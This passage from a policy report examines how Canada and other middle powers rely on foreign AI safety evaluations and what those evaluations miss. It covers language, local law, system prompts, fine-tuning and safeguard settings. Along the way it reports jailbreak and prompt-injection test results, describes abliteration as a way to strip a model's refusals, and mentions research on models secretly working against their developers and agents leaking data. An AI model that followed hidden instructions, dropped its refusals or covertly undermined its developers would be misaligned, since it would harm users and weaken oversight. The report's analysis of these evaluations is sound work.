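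Testing an open-weight model also does not replace testing the closed one. If GLM-5.2 handles benefit applications well, the ministry has learned very little about GPT-6 Astra. The ministry could still use the open model to check its synthetic data, by running that model in India on both real and synthetic applications and comparing the error rates. If the model made twice as many errors on the real ones, the synthetic set would be too easy, and the ministry could improve it before sending it to the foreign model. This would not catch errors that only the closed model makes, and the ministry would need staff who can design such a comparison.

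## Canada's dependence and the reach of the United States

Canada is in a stronger position than India or the Gulf states. It has a company that trains large language models, three well-known research institutes and a public AI safety institute. But the strongest models on sale in Canada come from American companies, and most of what the Canadian government knows about their dangers comes from tests in the United States and Britain. The American government can restrict both the models and the tests.

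### The strategy of June 2026

The Canadian government launched its AI strategy on 4 June 2026, eight days before the American directive that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) describes heavy dependence on foreign infrastructure. Canadian researchers train models on foreign cloud platforms, companies store sensitive data abroad, and the government runs on infrastructure that Canada does not own. Foreign companies own and control most of the data centres and cloud services in the country, and the GPUs are made overseas. At the launch, Prime Minister Mark Carney warned that foreign entities could access Canadian data while Canada "lacks the leverage to push back", AP reported.

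The strategy's response is a "build-partner-buy" rule, under which Canada will build its key capabilities at home whenever possible, and partner with trusted allies or buy existing products when appropriate. The strategy does not define when buying is appropriate, so a purchasing officer could not use the rule to decide a particular case. Its requirements for infrastructure are stricter. Infrastructure must run under Canadian control and law, and not on platforms that could be "restricted or withdrawn at the discretion of a foreign government".

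The directive soon provided an example. Carney concluded that Canada had to build alternatives and diversify, according to Omni's *Kanada efter AI-stoppet*, a Swedish report that cites Bloomberg. A co-author of the Canadian study *Sovereign by Design* argues in Policy Options that sovereignty means being free from coercion and having other options if someone turns off a key tool. By that standard, Canada also needs more than one source of safety evidence. The strategy covers safety under a separate heading, trust, and does not list foreign testing as a dependency.

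### Sovereign compute

The government began spending on domestic compute before the new strategy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister's answers in parliament, breaks down the C$2 billion Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy of December 2024.

| Programme | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Challenge | C$700 million | Help Canadian AI companies grow |
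| AI Compute Access Fund | Up to C$300 million | Lower the price of compute for smaller businesses |
| Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program | C$705 million | Build a Canadian-owned supercomputer |
| Secure computing facility | C$95 million | A facility led by two federal agencies |
| Short-term expansion | C$200 million | Enlarge existing research and health-data systems |

In its June strategy, the government added C$700 million to the Access Fund, which had allocated only C$66 million by May. It also promised to finish the supercomputer for researchers and smaller companies by 2031. It had announced C$925.6 million for public AI infrastructure in Budget 2025, but C$800 million of that was money it had already set aside.

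The private plans are larger. Officials asked for proposals for data centres of more than 100 megawatts that meet strong sovereignty requirements, and received over 160. The strategy mentions partnerships, still being finalised, that could provide 850 megawatts by 2030, about 15 percent of the 5.5 gigawatts it estimates the country will need for commercial use by then. The government expects large cloud companies, most of them foreign, to supply much of the rest.

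Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November budget, describes a further plan to give Canadian companies access to 500 megawatts of sovereign capacity. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in BetaKit's *Q&A* that the government might buy capacity and resell it, or guarantee the financing of new sites, but had not chosen the exact methods. It is unclear whether the 500 megawatts are part of the 850.

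This capacity would let Canada test even the largest open-weight models without permission, but it would make little difference for closed American ones.

### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere, a Toronto company founded in 2019, sells language models only to businesses and governments. The strategy calls it one of a handful of frontier developers in the world. That description is generous if "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models, since Cohere concentrates on business use and customers with sensitive data.

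In 2026 Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, a German developer. Outlook India reports that the Canadian and German governments backed the deal, which created a company worth about $20 billion with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and that it was meant to offer a sovereign alternative to American technology companies. The purchase fits the "partner" part of the rule. Canada and Germany had launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February, under which they plan to use common models and develop shared evaluation standards and benchmarks.

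The Canadian government then agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. Solomon told BetaKit that taxpayers should not expect to learn much more about the terms. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has had an agreement with Cohere on research and testing since 2025, so a government body may now test the products of a company the government partly owns. India and the UAE have similar conflicts of interest. In Canada, the public also cannot see whether the investment gives the government a vote, a board seat or any right to information about the models.

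Like Falcon and EKA-1, Cohere's models can run on the customer's own machines, so a department can test the copy it uses, but they are not a substitute for Mythos or GPT-6 Astra.

Canada and Germany will also invest C$150 million and €100 million respectively in LawZero, a Montreal non-profit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that does AI safety research. LawZero aims to build a new kind of AI that could oversee the agents other companies deploy. If it succeeds, Canada would have its own means of monitoring foreign systems in use. But this is long-term research, and it does not replace testing the models Canadians use now.

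### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The Canadian institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The June strategy promised another C$50 million, and on 3 December 2026 Solomon added C$2 million for research on cyber defence (Global News, 2026). The C$102 million total is roughly half of UK AISI's £100 million, and the Canadian institute spends its money differently. More than half of the original budget, C$27 million, went to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which awards grants to academics. The National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. A small policy office in the innovation ministry coordinates both.

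This design follows from the original purpose. The Logic noted in 2024 that Britain and the United States had set up their institutes partly to test models that developers submitted voluntarily, while Ottawa planned to fund researchers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) gives no staff figure for the institute. It lists the following work:

- ten research grants on subjects such as misinformation and trustworthy models
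- two longer projects, one on AI-generated material in court cases and one on bias against dialects
- 13 projects with the National Research Council, including deepfake detection, the risks of autonomous agents and new benchmarks
- a research agenda on AI-generated content, published with Australia in July 2025
- joint model tests with other institutes, to which Canada contributed in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu

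The language tests come closest to what a Canadian ministry needs. The strategy promises that AI systems in government will work equally well in English and French. An ordinary user account is enough to check this, and a foreign institute has little reason to run the tests for Canada.

Two government documents describe the use of the new C$50 million differently. The strategy promises "transparent evaluations of AI models", which suggests that the institute will test models and publish the results. That would make it more like UK AISI. The briefing note, dated four days later, refers to "transparency evaluations", which could mean checking how much developers disclose, and the institute could do that without access to any model.

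Neither document mentions a legal right to test foreign models. The strategy says only that Canada will work with frontier companies and international partners to protect critical systems. In November Canada signed an international declaration on AI safety and security with other governments and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Declarations of this kind are usually voluntary, so a developer that signs one can still refuse an evaluator.

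Canada has gained some access through political pressure. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by a user whom OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT, the government said Minister Solomon would ask the institute to examine the company's model. In April he announced that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report (CityNews, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). The protocols are presumably the company's rules for handling dangerous users. The institute would need to test the model and its filters to learn whether OpenAI's staff and systems follow those rules.

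The institute may soon need stronger evidence. Canada plans a Trusted AI Certification programme to help people identify trustworthy products, and wants 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 percent when it wrote the strategy. If an American developer seeks certification for a closed model, the certifier can ask for the developer's own results, use British or American reports, or test the public version with its safeguards on. The strategy does not say which of these would be enough.

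### Mythos in Ottawa

On 2 June 2026, Solomon confirmed that Canada had joined Project Glasswing. *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (Global News, 2026) reports that the government got access through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency. Anthropic had just extended the programme to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. By then, existing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

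The directive came ten days later. Its effect on Canada is uncertain. It covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but Canada had joined a week before Anthropic released either, so the Cyber Centre must have started with the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that its other models remained available. However, Australia's security agencies had received Mythos Preview at about the same time, and ACS's *Australia loses access to Anthropic's most advanced AI* reports that they lost access.

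Canadians regained access to Fable 5 in July, after the United States lifted its ban (Riehl, 2026, *Canadians can once again access Anthropic's Fable after US lifts ban*). Ottawa does not appear to have announced whether the Cyber Centre kept Mythos Preview or later received Mythos 5.

Like CERT-In in India, the Cyber Centre received Mythos for scanning software, not for evaluating the model, and Solomon did not mention a role for the Canadian institute. Canada's need for better defences became clear in late November, when an intruder, apparently using AI, broke into the online system that handles permits for exporting military goods. The breach affected 4,600 people and organisations and 125,000 documents.

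In early October, the private American research group Transluce had already warned Canada about a separate incident, in which an AI system appeared to have tried to break into Library and Archives Canada, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada's military export system, government says*. The institute's December funding is meant to help it detect such threats earlier and study attacks and the security of AI agents.

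### How Washington reaches chips, models and data

The United States can influence each of the three inputs to Canadian AI by a different legal route.

The United States controls access to chips through export rules. Snow, in *The myth of AI independence*, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at roughly 90 percent and notes that its only serious rival, AMD, is also American. American rules have long let most goods into Canada without a licence, so Canadian companies have generally not needed the company-specific approval that G42 received. The Commerce Department could change those rules, and Canada has few alternatives to American chips. AMD recently bought the Canadian chip designer Taalas, and Tenstorrent, another company with Canadian founders, is now based in the United States.

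For models, the department used the June letter, which made no exception for Canadians despite their favourable treatment on goods. The letter's legal basis was doubtful, but *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points to other laws that may also apply, including the rules on arms exports and the president's emergency economic powers. If a court decided that remote use is not an export, the US government could still try to use one of those laws.

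A company can also restrict a model to its home country without an order. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the first, limited release of GPT-5.6 to the United States.

One argument that such controls do not last comes from the 1990s, when the American government restricted exports of strong encryption and the policy failed once the software was freely available around the world. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) identifies two differences between encryption and AI. Developers serve closed models from their own computers and can cut off a customer at once, and most frontier models need a data centre to run. Both differences apply less to open-weight models, which keep improving and which a state with its own data centres can run. Canada's support for open-source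 AI is therefore also a hedge against American controls, and according to the strategy, open models make outside evaluation easier.

Under the CLOUD Act, American authorities can require a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored abroad. The law grew out of a dispute that began in 2013, when American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover emails stored abroad. Congress passed the Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court.

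Under the Act, investigators still need a warrant or another legal order, and the provider must be subject to American jurisdiction. Jurisdiction is easy to establish over an American-owned provider, but a foreign company with enough American business can also receive an order. Snow reports that Microsoft could not promise French legislators that it would never hand French citizens' data to American authorities without France's approval. A Canadian department that stores its prompts, files and logs with an American cloud company, including any real records it uses to test a model there, has the same exposure whether the data is in Toronto or Virginia. A department that runs Cohere's model on its own machines avoids this, because no provider holds the data.

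The Act also allows the United States to make agreements under which each country's investigators can send orders directly to the other's providers. Britain and Australia have such agreements, and Canada opened negotiations on one in 2022. An agreement would help Canadian police obtain a suspect's chat records from an American developer, but it would not help the Canadian institute evaluate a model, because these agreements cover evidence of serious crimes.

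### What US CAISI tests, and for whom

US CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and gave it a new list of tasks:

- agree voluntary testing arrangements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons
- assess American and adversary AI systems, including possible back doors in the latter
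- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, together with the rest of NIST
- represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments

US CAISI has instructions to argue against restrictions on American models that Washington considers excessive. It might still test models honestly, and it and UK AISI were careful about the limits of their tests of Kimi K3. But the instructions should concern a foreign government that relies on its results, for example when a Canadian regulator is deciding whether an American model needs a restriction.

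The agreements with developers began in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. Google and Microsoft followed in 2026. The institute can share its findings with the developer and other American agencies without publishing them. In late 2024, though, the American and British institutes published joint reports on two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before or around their release. US CAISI's most detailed later reports are about Chinese models such as GLM-5.2. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked US CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. A Canadian official can therefore learn more from US CAISI about GLM-5.2 than about a current American model that Ottawa is more likely to buy.

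Allies get more than the public, but mostly through separate agreements. Britain has had one with the American institute since 2024. Canada and the United States both belong to the international network of safety institutes, which runs joint testing exercises, but Canada's bilateral arrangements are mainly with other countries. The 2025 briefing note describes a partnership with UK AISI, which the two countries have since renewed, and the strategy mentions shared evaluation work with Australia. The strategy's list of AI partnerships has sections for Europe, the Indo-Pacific and the Middle East, but none for the United States.

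Ottawa may learn more through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In 2026, the members' cybersecurity agencies jointly warned about AI-assisted attacks. Information shared through the alliance goes to intelligence and cyber agencies, which would not normally pass it to a health department choosing a chatbot.

### The export programme and what a buyer can inspect

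The American government restricts some AI exports and promotes others. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program to spread American technology and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign markets, including chips, servers and cloud services, data pipelines, models, security measures, and applications for uses such as health care or education. The companies must name the target countries and explain who will build, own and operate the data centres. The Commerce Department selects packages after consulting other agencies, and the government can support them with loans, guarantees, investment and diplomatic help.

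A buyer would get all three inputs from one supplier group, with American law attached to each. The order requires proposals to comply with American export controls and end-user policies, so the seller must keep checking on the buyer, but it does not require equivalent checks on the seller. The security item in the package covers protecting models and systems, for example from theft or intrusion. The order does not require anyone to test the model's dangerous capabilities, measure its accuracy in the buyer's languages or hand over existing results. Companies could include an evaluation in their offer, and US CAISI could supply one, but a buyer would have to ask.

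The Commerce Department would have several roles in such a sale, because it chooses the packages, can stop a model's export by letter, and runs the institute that tests the models. In his letter of 26 June partly restoring Mythos 5, Lutnick wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners. That judgement was about American security, and a foreign buyer could not see the evidence for it.

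Private evaluators may soon give buyers more to read. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. That is far more than METR's investigators got after the Hugging Face break-in. Each has its own subject:

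- Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it discovers.

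OpenAI says reports will follow, which a ministry in Ottawa could read like anyone else. They may be the best evidence yet about how OpenAI controls its models, but they will probably contain little about the French-language accuracy of a government service or the filters a cloud company has added. OpenAI has also linked the work to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. No foreign government is a party to it, so a foreign customer cannot enforce it.

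After the June shutdown, Solicitors Journal advised lawyers to review the clauses on export controls, suspension and termination in AI contracts. A Canadian department could use its contract to require the supplier to name the exact model version, provide the evaluation reports for that version and let the Canadian institute test it. Large suppliers may allow such testing only for their biggest customers. Cohere would have more reason to agree, because the Canadian government is both a shareholder and a customer.

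## What a foreign evaluation leaves untested

An evaluation from London or Washington may accurately describe a system that the Canadian department reading it does not use. The evaluators tested one version of a model, with particular filters and tools, to answer their own government's questions. The international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), uses the term external validity for whether test results also hold in real conditions. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to imitate the intended use as closely as is practical. But the guidance covers automated tests of capability and leaves out agents, safeguards and the interpretation of results, all of which a department relying on a foreign evaluation needs help with.

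### Language

In June 2025 the network tested whether models' safeguards hold in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, which Singapore's institute led. The institutes translated about 700 English prompts by hand and by machine, and native speakers checked the results. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered them. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, then people who knew the language graded it too, and the human grade counted when the two differed.

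On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Most languages' averages were slightly below English, and none was more than 10 to 15 points below. But in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. Generalising from the English results would therefore have overestimated how well the models handled jailbreaking in other languages and underestimated how well they handled privacy.

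The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 percent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin ones. When they disagreed, it was most often because the answer gave harmful information after a warning, and the automated grader accepted it because of the warning. An institute that tested a model in Telugu without any Telugu speakers would probably miss some of these answers.

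The exercise is better evidence that language matters than of how much it matters. The institutes ran most tests once, had few graders for each language, and tested only two models, neither near today's frontier. Some translated prompts kept English names or references to Japanese celebrities, which made them less natural than real users' questions.

A month later, the network tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, this time including Hindi (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but either led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction or were vague enough that a careless agent could leak something.

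| | Chat test, June 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two open-weight models | A larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one |
| Size | About 700 prompts in each fully tested language | 156 tasks in each language |
| Average success | 85.1% and 73.7% acceptable answers | About 46% and 23% passes |
| Disagreement between automated and human graders | Up to 18.9% | 15–36% for one grader, 23–41% for the other |

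The models and tasks differed, so the fall in success does not measure how much riskier agents are. The agent pass rate is also hard to interpret because an agent could fail by doing something harmful, refusing a harmless task, or being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed about 30 percent of harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. The French team concluded that evaluators should report each type of task separately.

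In Hindi, the agents passed about 37 percent of the tasks, three points fewer than in English. Across two models and 156 tasks, that difference is nine or ten runs and could easily be due to chance. The details are more useful to an Indian ministry than the total. The smaller model replied in Hindi on only 71 percent of the Hindi tasks. In one task, an agent failed because it translated Hindi names into English and the tool needed an exact match. Another agent kept the original names and succeeded. A ministry that compares benefit applications with citizens' records would have the same problem. The weaker of the two automated graders disagreed with the human graders on 44 percent of the Hindi fraud tasks and 52 percent of the tasks on sensitive information, so its grades were little better than guesses.

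India is not a member of the network, and the tests included Hindi and Telugu because Singapore and Canada provided people who know them. No member is an Arabic-speaking country, and neither exercise included Arabic. US CAISI did test Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot AI model, in Arabic in November 2025, but only to measure political censorship. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Arabic or Spanish. An evaluator using only English would have missed most of the censorship. An Emirati official cannot tell from this result whether the model refuses dangerous requests in Arabic or reads a food-import rule correctly.

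Singapore also organised a 2026 red-teaming challenge in which participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages. They found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Local law and institutions

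A correctly translated prompt can still be written for the wrong country. The Canadian institute had to choose an audience for its Cantonese prompts because Cantonese speakers live under several legal systems. It chose Hong Kong and adapted details such as technical copyright terms. Cantonese is also one of the ten languages most spoken at home in Canada, so even the Canadian results may not fit Canadian users exactly.

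Singapore's team adapted the Hindi agent tests by replacing M-Pesa, a Kenyan payment service, with Airtel Money, and some references to IBAN, an international bank account number format, with UPI, an Indian payment system. These changes made the tasks more realistic but did not cover Indian law. For example, whether a widow qualifies for a particular benefit depends on an Indian statute, and a foreign evaluator has little reason to check that a model applies it correctly.

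Law can also determine what counts as a failure. The graders of the agent tests sometimes disagreed about whether it was safe to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. This is normal medical practice in some countries but may need the patient's consent in others. The Kenyan team found that the better of the two models sometimes compiled patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed. A team with different privacy rules might have graded this differently.

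Few governments can make a developer fill these gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that, in its sample, only the European Union imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. A ministry elsewhere would have to write such a duty into its contract or run the tests itself.

### System prompt, tools and connected data

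The supplier of a ministry's AI system adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request) and connects the model to tools and databases. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) notes that much evaluation research has nevertheless concentrated on the model. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, which covers a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms, gives a practical reason to test the whole system: each link to existing data and software adds a place where something can go wrong.

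Small differences in instructions can affect test scores. For the mathematics questions in its evaluation of GLM-5.2, US CAISI used a short prompt from the developer that only told the model how to set out its answer. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without this prompt. A ministry's system prompt is usually much longer, with rules about tone, confidentiality and the cases a clerk must see, and no foreign institute has tested the model with that prompt.

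Such rules can also fail. In January 2026 the Korean and Singaporean institutes reported a joint test of agents that handle sensitive data in everyday tasks, such as customer service and office work. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the aim as checking whether an agent can finish a multi-step task without leaking data. The figures come from a vendor's newsletter, TinyFish's *Agents that complete the task can still leak*, so they deserve some caution. Over 660 runs, the best model met about 85 percent of the correctness criteria and 84 percent of the safety criteria, but only 40 percent of its runs were both fully correct and fully safe. None of the weakest model's runs were. Agents leaked data even when the system prompt told them how to handle it.

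Errors accumulating across checks could explain the gap between 84 and 40 percent. An agent that passed each of five independent checks 84 percent of the time would pass all five only about 42 percent of the time. It could do worse on a ministry's task with twenty steps. The average score from a foreign test may therefore look reassuring even when most complete cases contain at least one error.

Attackers can also exploit connected data. In a simulated office, US CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to test whether GLM-5.2 would follow them. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. An automated search for new attacks on one task then found some that succeeded, although GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models. The test is fairly close to the benefits ministry's situation, where strangers write the documents that the model reads. But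 the ministry's documents are scanned forms in other languages, and its agent can reach citizens' records, so an attack that failed in the simulated office might work at the ministry, or the reverse.

### Fine-tuning and compression

Sovereign AI programmes often aim to fine-tune a foreign model so that it learns local languages and rules. Fine-tuning changes the weights that the evaluators tested. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests through training, so further training can weaken its refusals, even if nobody intends this and the new examples are harmless.

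Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the refusals on purpose, for instance by editing the model (abliteration). US CAISI did not test any altered version of GLM-5.2. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because they cover only what a user can achieve by writing prompts. A ministry that fine-tunes GLM-5.2 on benefit records would therefore need to repeat the refusal tests afterwards, which takes fairly little work if it runs the same questions before and after the training and compares the answers.

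Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with less precision. Using 8 bits per weight instead of the original 16 halves the memory GLM-5.2 needs. US CAISI ran the 8-bit version because Z.ai appears to serve its customers that way. To check that compression had not damaged the model, US CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, one in science and one in mathematics, and got matching results.

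Those checks are good evidence about knowledge and reasoning, but they did not compare how often the compressed and uncompressed versions refuse dangerous requests. US CAISI's safeguard results therefore strictly apply only to the 8-bit version. An agency with fewer chips might compress the model further, to 4 bits. No foreign result would clearly apply to that version, so the agency would have to run its own tests of refusals and accuracy.

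### Safeguards that differ by customer

One model can have different protections for different customers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model, and their names at least made the difference visible. Often the difference is only a setting. US CAISI used several settings in its GLM-5.2 report:

- For capability tests, it switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, as it and UK AISI did again for Kimi K3.
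- For safeguard tests, it used the settings that the general public gets.
- It ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models on its own servers without any extra safeguards, as a customer who downloads them might.

The American models' refusal training stayed on throughout. A cyber score from the capability tests and a refusal rate from the safeguard tests would come from two different configurations of the same model.

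US CAISI also warns that results, especially for security and safeguards, could differ between Z.ai's online service and a downloaded copy. Z.ai may filter requests or answers on its own servers. A cloud company that resells the model may use different filters, and could change them if a government customer complains that they block legitimate requests. The ministry needs to know which service it has bought before it can choose the right figure from the report.

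The refusal rate an evaluation finds also depends on how its requests are worded. GLM-5.2 refused most cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused when US CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which do not state a malicious purpose.

### Later versions

A later version of Claude Mythos Preview did better than the version UK AISI tested in April. The change is clearer for DeepSeek R1 because US CAISI tested both the original and its update, R1-0528. On Cybench, a set of cyber tasks, R1 solved 16.7 percent and R1-0528 solved 35.5 percent. On a set of real software faults, the score rose from 25.4 to 44.6 percent. A report on R1 alone would have underestimated the update's scores by about half.

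A result can also go out of date while the model stays the same, because attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards. US CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2's cyber safeguards and chose the most effective one. That test does not cover jailbreaks written after July 2026.

### What the evaluator wanted to know

On 30 September 2025, US CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. US CAISI did this in response to the AI Action Plan, which called for tests of Chinese models. It also had to study the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and possible malign foreign influence.

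The findings follow those instructions closely:

- The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them.
- With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.
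- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.
- One American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.
- Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

The hijacking and jailbreak results are useful to any government, but the political results mainly reflect an American concern. iHLS reports that they rest on 190 questions about Chinese history and politics. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. The absolute difference in English is small. US CAISI's findings don't include a count of how often the models repeated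 official American narratives, which an Indian or Emirati evaluator might well want to see. They also don't cover how accurately the models answer questions about Indian law or questions in Gulf Arabic.

US Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Most of his department's foreign readers also rely on foreign AI, usually from the United States.

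National interest evidently influenced the choice of questions, but there is less reason to think it distorted the answers. In May 2026 US CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which did not help American companies. It also estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with models released only two months earlier. US CAISI's estimate is more credible because it committed to its whole set of benchmarks before it saw the results, while DeepSeek selected the benchmarks it used. US CAISI still decided what its set contained, however.

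US CAISI's duty to represent American interests also applies in the international network. NIST wrote in February 2026 that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. Other evaluators have their own priorities too. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute advises evaluators to begin by asking which decision their work will inform. This is sensible when time and money are short, but a foreign ministry with a different decision to make is likely to find that the evaluation leaves parts of its own question unanswered.

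### The risk that remains after a clean result

A simple calculation can show how much these gaps matter. The numbers that follow are an illustration, not estimates for any real model. Suppose there is a chance p that a system has one serious fault. The evaluation covers the part of the system's behaviour where the fault lies with probability c. If it does, the evaluators find the fault with probability s. The chance that the system still has the fault after a clean result is

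$$R = \frac{p(1 - cs)}{1 - pcs}$$

As an example of the formula, suppose 100 of 1,000 similar systems have a serious fault (p = 0.10) and the evaluation detects 80 percent of the faults it covers (s = 0.8). If it covers 70 percent of the possible faults, it covers those in 70 of the faulty systems and finds 56. The other 44 pass along with the 900 sound systems, so 44 of the 944 systems with a clean result, or 4.7 percent, are faulty.

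| Coverage c | Faults found | Faulty systems among those that pass | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 of 920 | 2.2% |
| 0.7 | 56 | 44 of 944 | 4.7% |
| 0.3 | 24 | 76 of 976 | 7.8% |

The risk was 10 percent before the evaluation, and a competent and honest foreign test with 30 percent coverage reduces it by less than a quarter. Coverage could easily be this low for a benefits service in Telugu if the model was tested mainly in English for cyber and weapons risks.

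In this example, a government would reduce the risk more by running a mediocre test of its own than by making the foreign one perfect. If the foreign evaluators became perfect, so that s rose to 1, the remaining risk at 30 percent coverage would fall only to 7.2 percent. If a second foreign institute instead tested the same subjects, independently and equally well, the risk would be 7.3 percent. But if the ministry tested the 70 percent that the foreign evaluators had not covered, and found only half of the faults there, 41 faulty systems would pass along with 900 sound ones, and the risk would be 4.4 percent.

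The formula assumes that each system has at most one fault and that every covered fault is equally likely to be found, but some faults are much better hidden than others. It also assumes no false alarms, so a sound system always passes. If the test wrongly failed one sound system in ten, only 810 sound ones would pass, and the remaining risk at 70 percent coverage would be 5.2 percent instead of 4.7 percent. Finally, it assumes that the institute publishes every serious fault it finds. If a developer removes bad results from a public report, the real risk rises but the ministry sees no change.

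Coverage is the hardest number to know. Faults are not spread evenly across topics, so the share of topics in the foreign report does not measure it. A ministry could make a rough estimate by listing the ways its service could seriously harm someone and marking those that the foreign evaluators tested in similar conditions. Even a poor estimate would be better than treating a clean result as if coverage were complete.

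### Findings that carry over

The formula applies to results that show no dangerous ability. Coverage matters much less when evaluators find that a model can do something dangerous, because one success proves that the ability exists. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and every system built on it inherits them. Mythos Preview took over UK AISI's simulated company network. The Indian government does not need to repeat that test in Hindi to conclude that someone using the model without its safeguards could attack a poorly defended network in India.

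The conclusion applies to the model, but not necessarily to every product that contains it. A public version may have filters that block the attack, heavy compression might make the model worse at it, and fine-tuning could make the model better or worse at it. But the most capable version is usually the relevant one for a government planning its defences, because a determined attacker would look for it. If the model is open-weight, the attacker only has to download it. US CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 will build exploits without refusing therefore matters as much to Canada or the United Arab Emirates as to the United States.

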